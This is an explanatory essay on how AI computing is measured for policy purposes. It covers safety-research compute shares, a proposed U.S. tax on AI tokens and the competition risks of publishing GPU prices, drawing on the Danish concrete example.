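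When chips differ in age, the share of computing a group receives also depends on the unit used to measure it. If a company has 80 million GPU-hours on new chips, which rent for $2.40 an hour, and 20 million on old chips, which are a third as fast and rent for $1.00 an hour, then giving safety researchers all of the old chips and none of the new ones gives them 20 per cent of the GPU-hours, 9.4 per cent of the rental value and 7.7 per cent of the operations.

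In September 2026, Anthropic proposed tracking how developers divide their computing, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and said that it planned to let independent evaluators check the numbers from inside. It also published an estimate that safety work took about 6 per cent of its research and development computing from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research, training and internal use made up about two-thirds of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of the year, so safety work's share of all computing was nearer 4 per cent, if the categories match. One week is also a short sample, since a large training run could halve the share without any cut in safety work.

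A pledge of money is easier to audit than a pledge of credits. OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent safety research, and anyone with access to the fund's accounts could check that the money arrived. How much research it pays for is harder to check, because the grant would buy 3.2 million H100-hours at $2.35 each but only 1.9 million at $4.00. The amount of research would be even less certain with a pledge of $7.5 million in credits, because the donor sets the price of its own service.

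### A tax on tokens

A tax on AI use requires the same choice of unit. Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced the U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in August to pay for public jobs if AI causes mass unemployment. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a service that tracks legislation, large AI companies would pay the higher of 2 per cent of the "fair market value" of the tokens they process and 3 per cent of their payments for AI services plus certain dealings with related companies. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) explains that those rates apply while unemployment is 5 per cent or less and increase as it rises further.

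The token calculation gives the higher tax only when the tokens are worth more than 1.5 times the revenue. If fair market value means list price, this happens when the average discount is more than a third. A company with $1 billion of usage at list price and a 20 per cent average discount would pay $24 million, based on its revenue. At a 50 per cent discount, it would pay $20 million, based on its tokens, because the tax on its revenue would be only $15 million.

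If fair market value means what customers actually pay, the revenue calculation always determines the tax on ordinary sales. The token calculation would then matter only for use that brings in little money, such as free accounts and possibly a developer's internal use, since PRIA's summary refers to tokens "processed". At list price, the tax on the $2,400 of AI that OpenAI's median researcher uses in a day would be $48, unless the bill's exclusion for some research applied. But *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, refers to the tokens companies sell, which would leave internal use out.

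Casar told the New York Times that taxing the higher sum stops companies from gaming the tax by redefining a token, in an interview quoted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*. A tax on value already resists this, because merging every two tokens into one and doubling the price would leave the value unchanged. A fixed charge per token would be easier to avoid and would fall very unevenly. A charge of $1 per million tokens would add 10 per cent to the price of GPT-6 Astra's input and 1,000 per cent to GPT-6 Luna's. The newsletter The AI Daily Brief also objects that a fixed charge becomes confiscatory as token prices fall.

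Irwin and colleagues also favour a charge set as a percentage of the bill, which fits the way sellers already charge for models. They would set separate rates for different families of models, because models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the number also varies by language. To check the token counts, they would start with tests from outside the model, then fall back on a standard rate for each type of model, and inspect the company's systems only if both failed. They concede that nobody has yet worked out how to do the first two reliably, so for now an auditor would have to inspect the company's systems.

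They prefer taxing tokens to taxing operations because a developer that halves the operations behind an answer would halve its operations tax but not its token tax. This reasoning depends on the price staying the same. If competition forces the developer to pass on the saving, a percentage tax on the bill also falls.

Open-weight models have no bill to tax, but Casar's office says a company deploying one would pay if it used the model to cut workforce costs. The tax authority would then have to choose a market price for the model's tokens, much as a regulator has to choose one for GPU-hours. Economists at the Brookings Institution doubt that the effort would be worthwhile because they expect a specific AI tax to slow adoption and perhaps raise too little to help much with the national debt, according to Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

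### The case against publishing prices

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep quantities and dates private, as well as prices. If a rival learned that a laboratory had reserved 50,000 GPUs from March, it could guess when the laboratory's next large training run would start.

Publishing what customers pay can also raise prices for everyone. When a market has few sellers, they might all prefer to keep prices high, but each can gain by secretly offering a large customer a discount. If a government publishes the discounted price, the other sellers see it and match it, so the first seller gains little and has less reason to offer the discount.

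The best-known example comes from Denmark, where in 1993 the competition authority began publishing the prices that individual companies actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions, hoping that customers would shop around. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard, in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination? A Concrete Case* (1997), found that average prices for those grades rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year. They considered a stronger economy and a shortage of capacity as explanations, but judged better coordination between sellers more likely.

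This evidence comes from one product in one small country, and the authority was not running an experiment. Concrete is also unusually easy to compare and is not hauled far, so each region had few sellers. GPU contracts differ in length, size, networking and services, which makes a rival's discount harder to interpret. But the parallel is closer for the largest contracts and the most capable models, where buyers may have only three or four suppliers.

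Delay, aggregation and confidential filing all reduce the danger, at some cost:

- **Delay.** A price published six months late is less useful for policing a secret discount on monthly rentals. It does little to hide a three-year contract, whose price is still in force.
- **Aggregation.** An average hides individual deals only if enough sellers contribute. If three equal sellers have a published average of $2.40, the one charging $2.00 knows that the other two average $2.60.
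- **Confidential filing.** A regulator can see every contract without showing rivals. The public then has to trust the regulator to check the figures and keep them safe.

American competition agencies once issued guidance for health care, which other industries also followed, that treated a price survey as low-risk if an independent party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five companies contributed to each figure, and no company supplied more than a quarter of the data behind a figure. The agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023, and the Justice Department called it outdated. A five-company minimum might prevent anyone from publishing an average price for the most capable models.

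Quantities are safer to publish than prices, because a rival can learn little about any one discount from a yearly total of GPU-hours or operations. A developer could file the complete form with its regulator immediately, then publish it with the price columns blank after the training run ends. A bill in Congress would require some of this disclosure. According to PRIA's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, companies would have to disclose the computing power behind each model, along with its training data and test results, to the Federal Trade Commission and the public.
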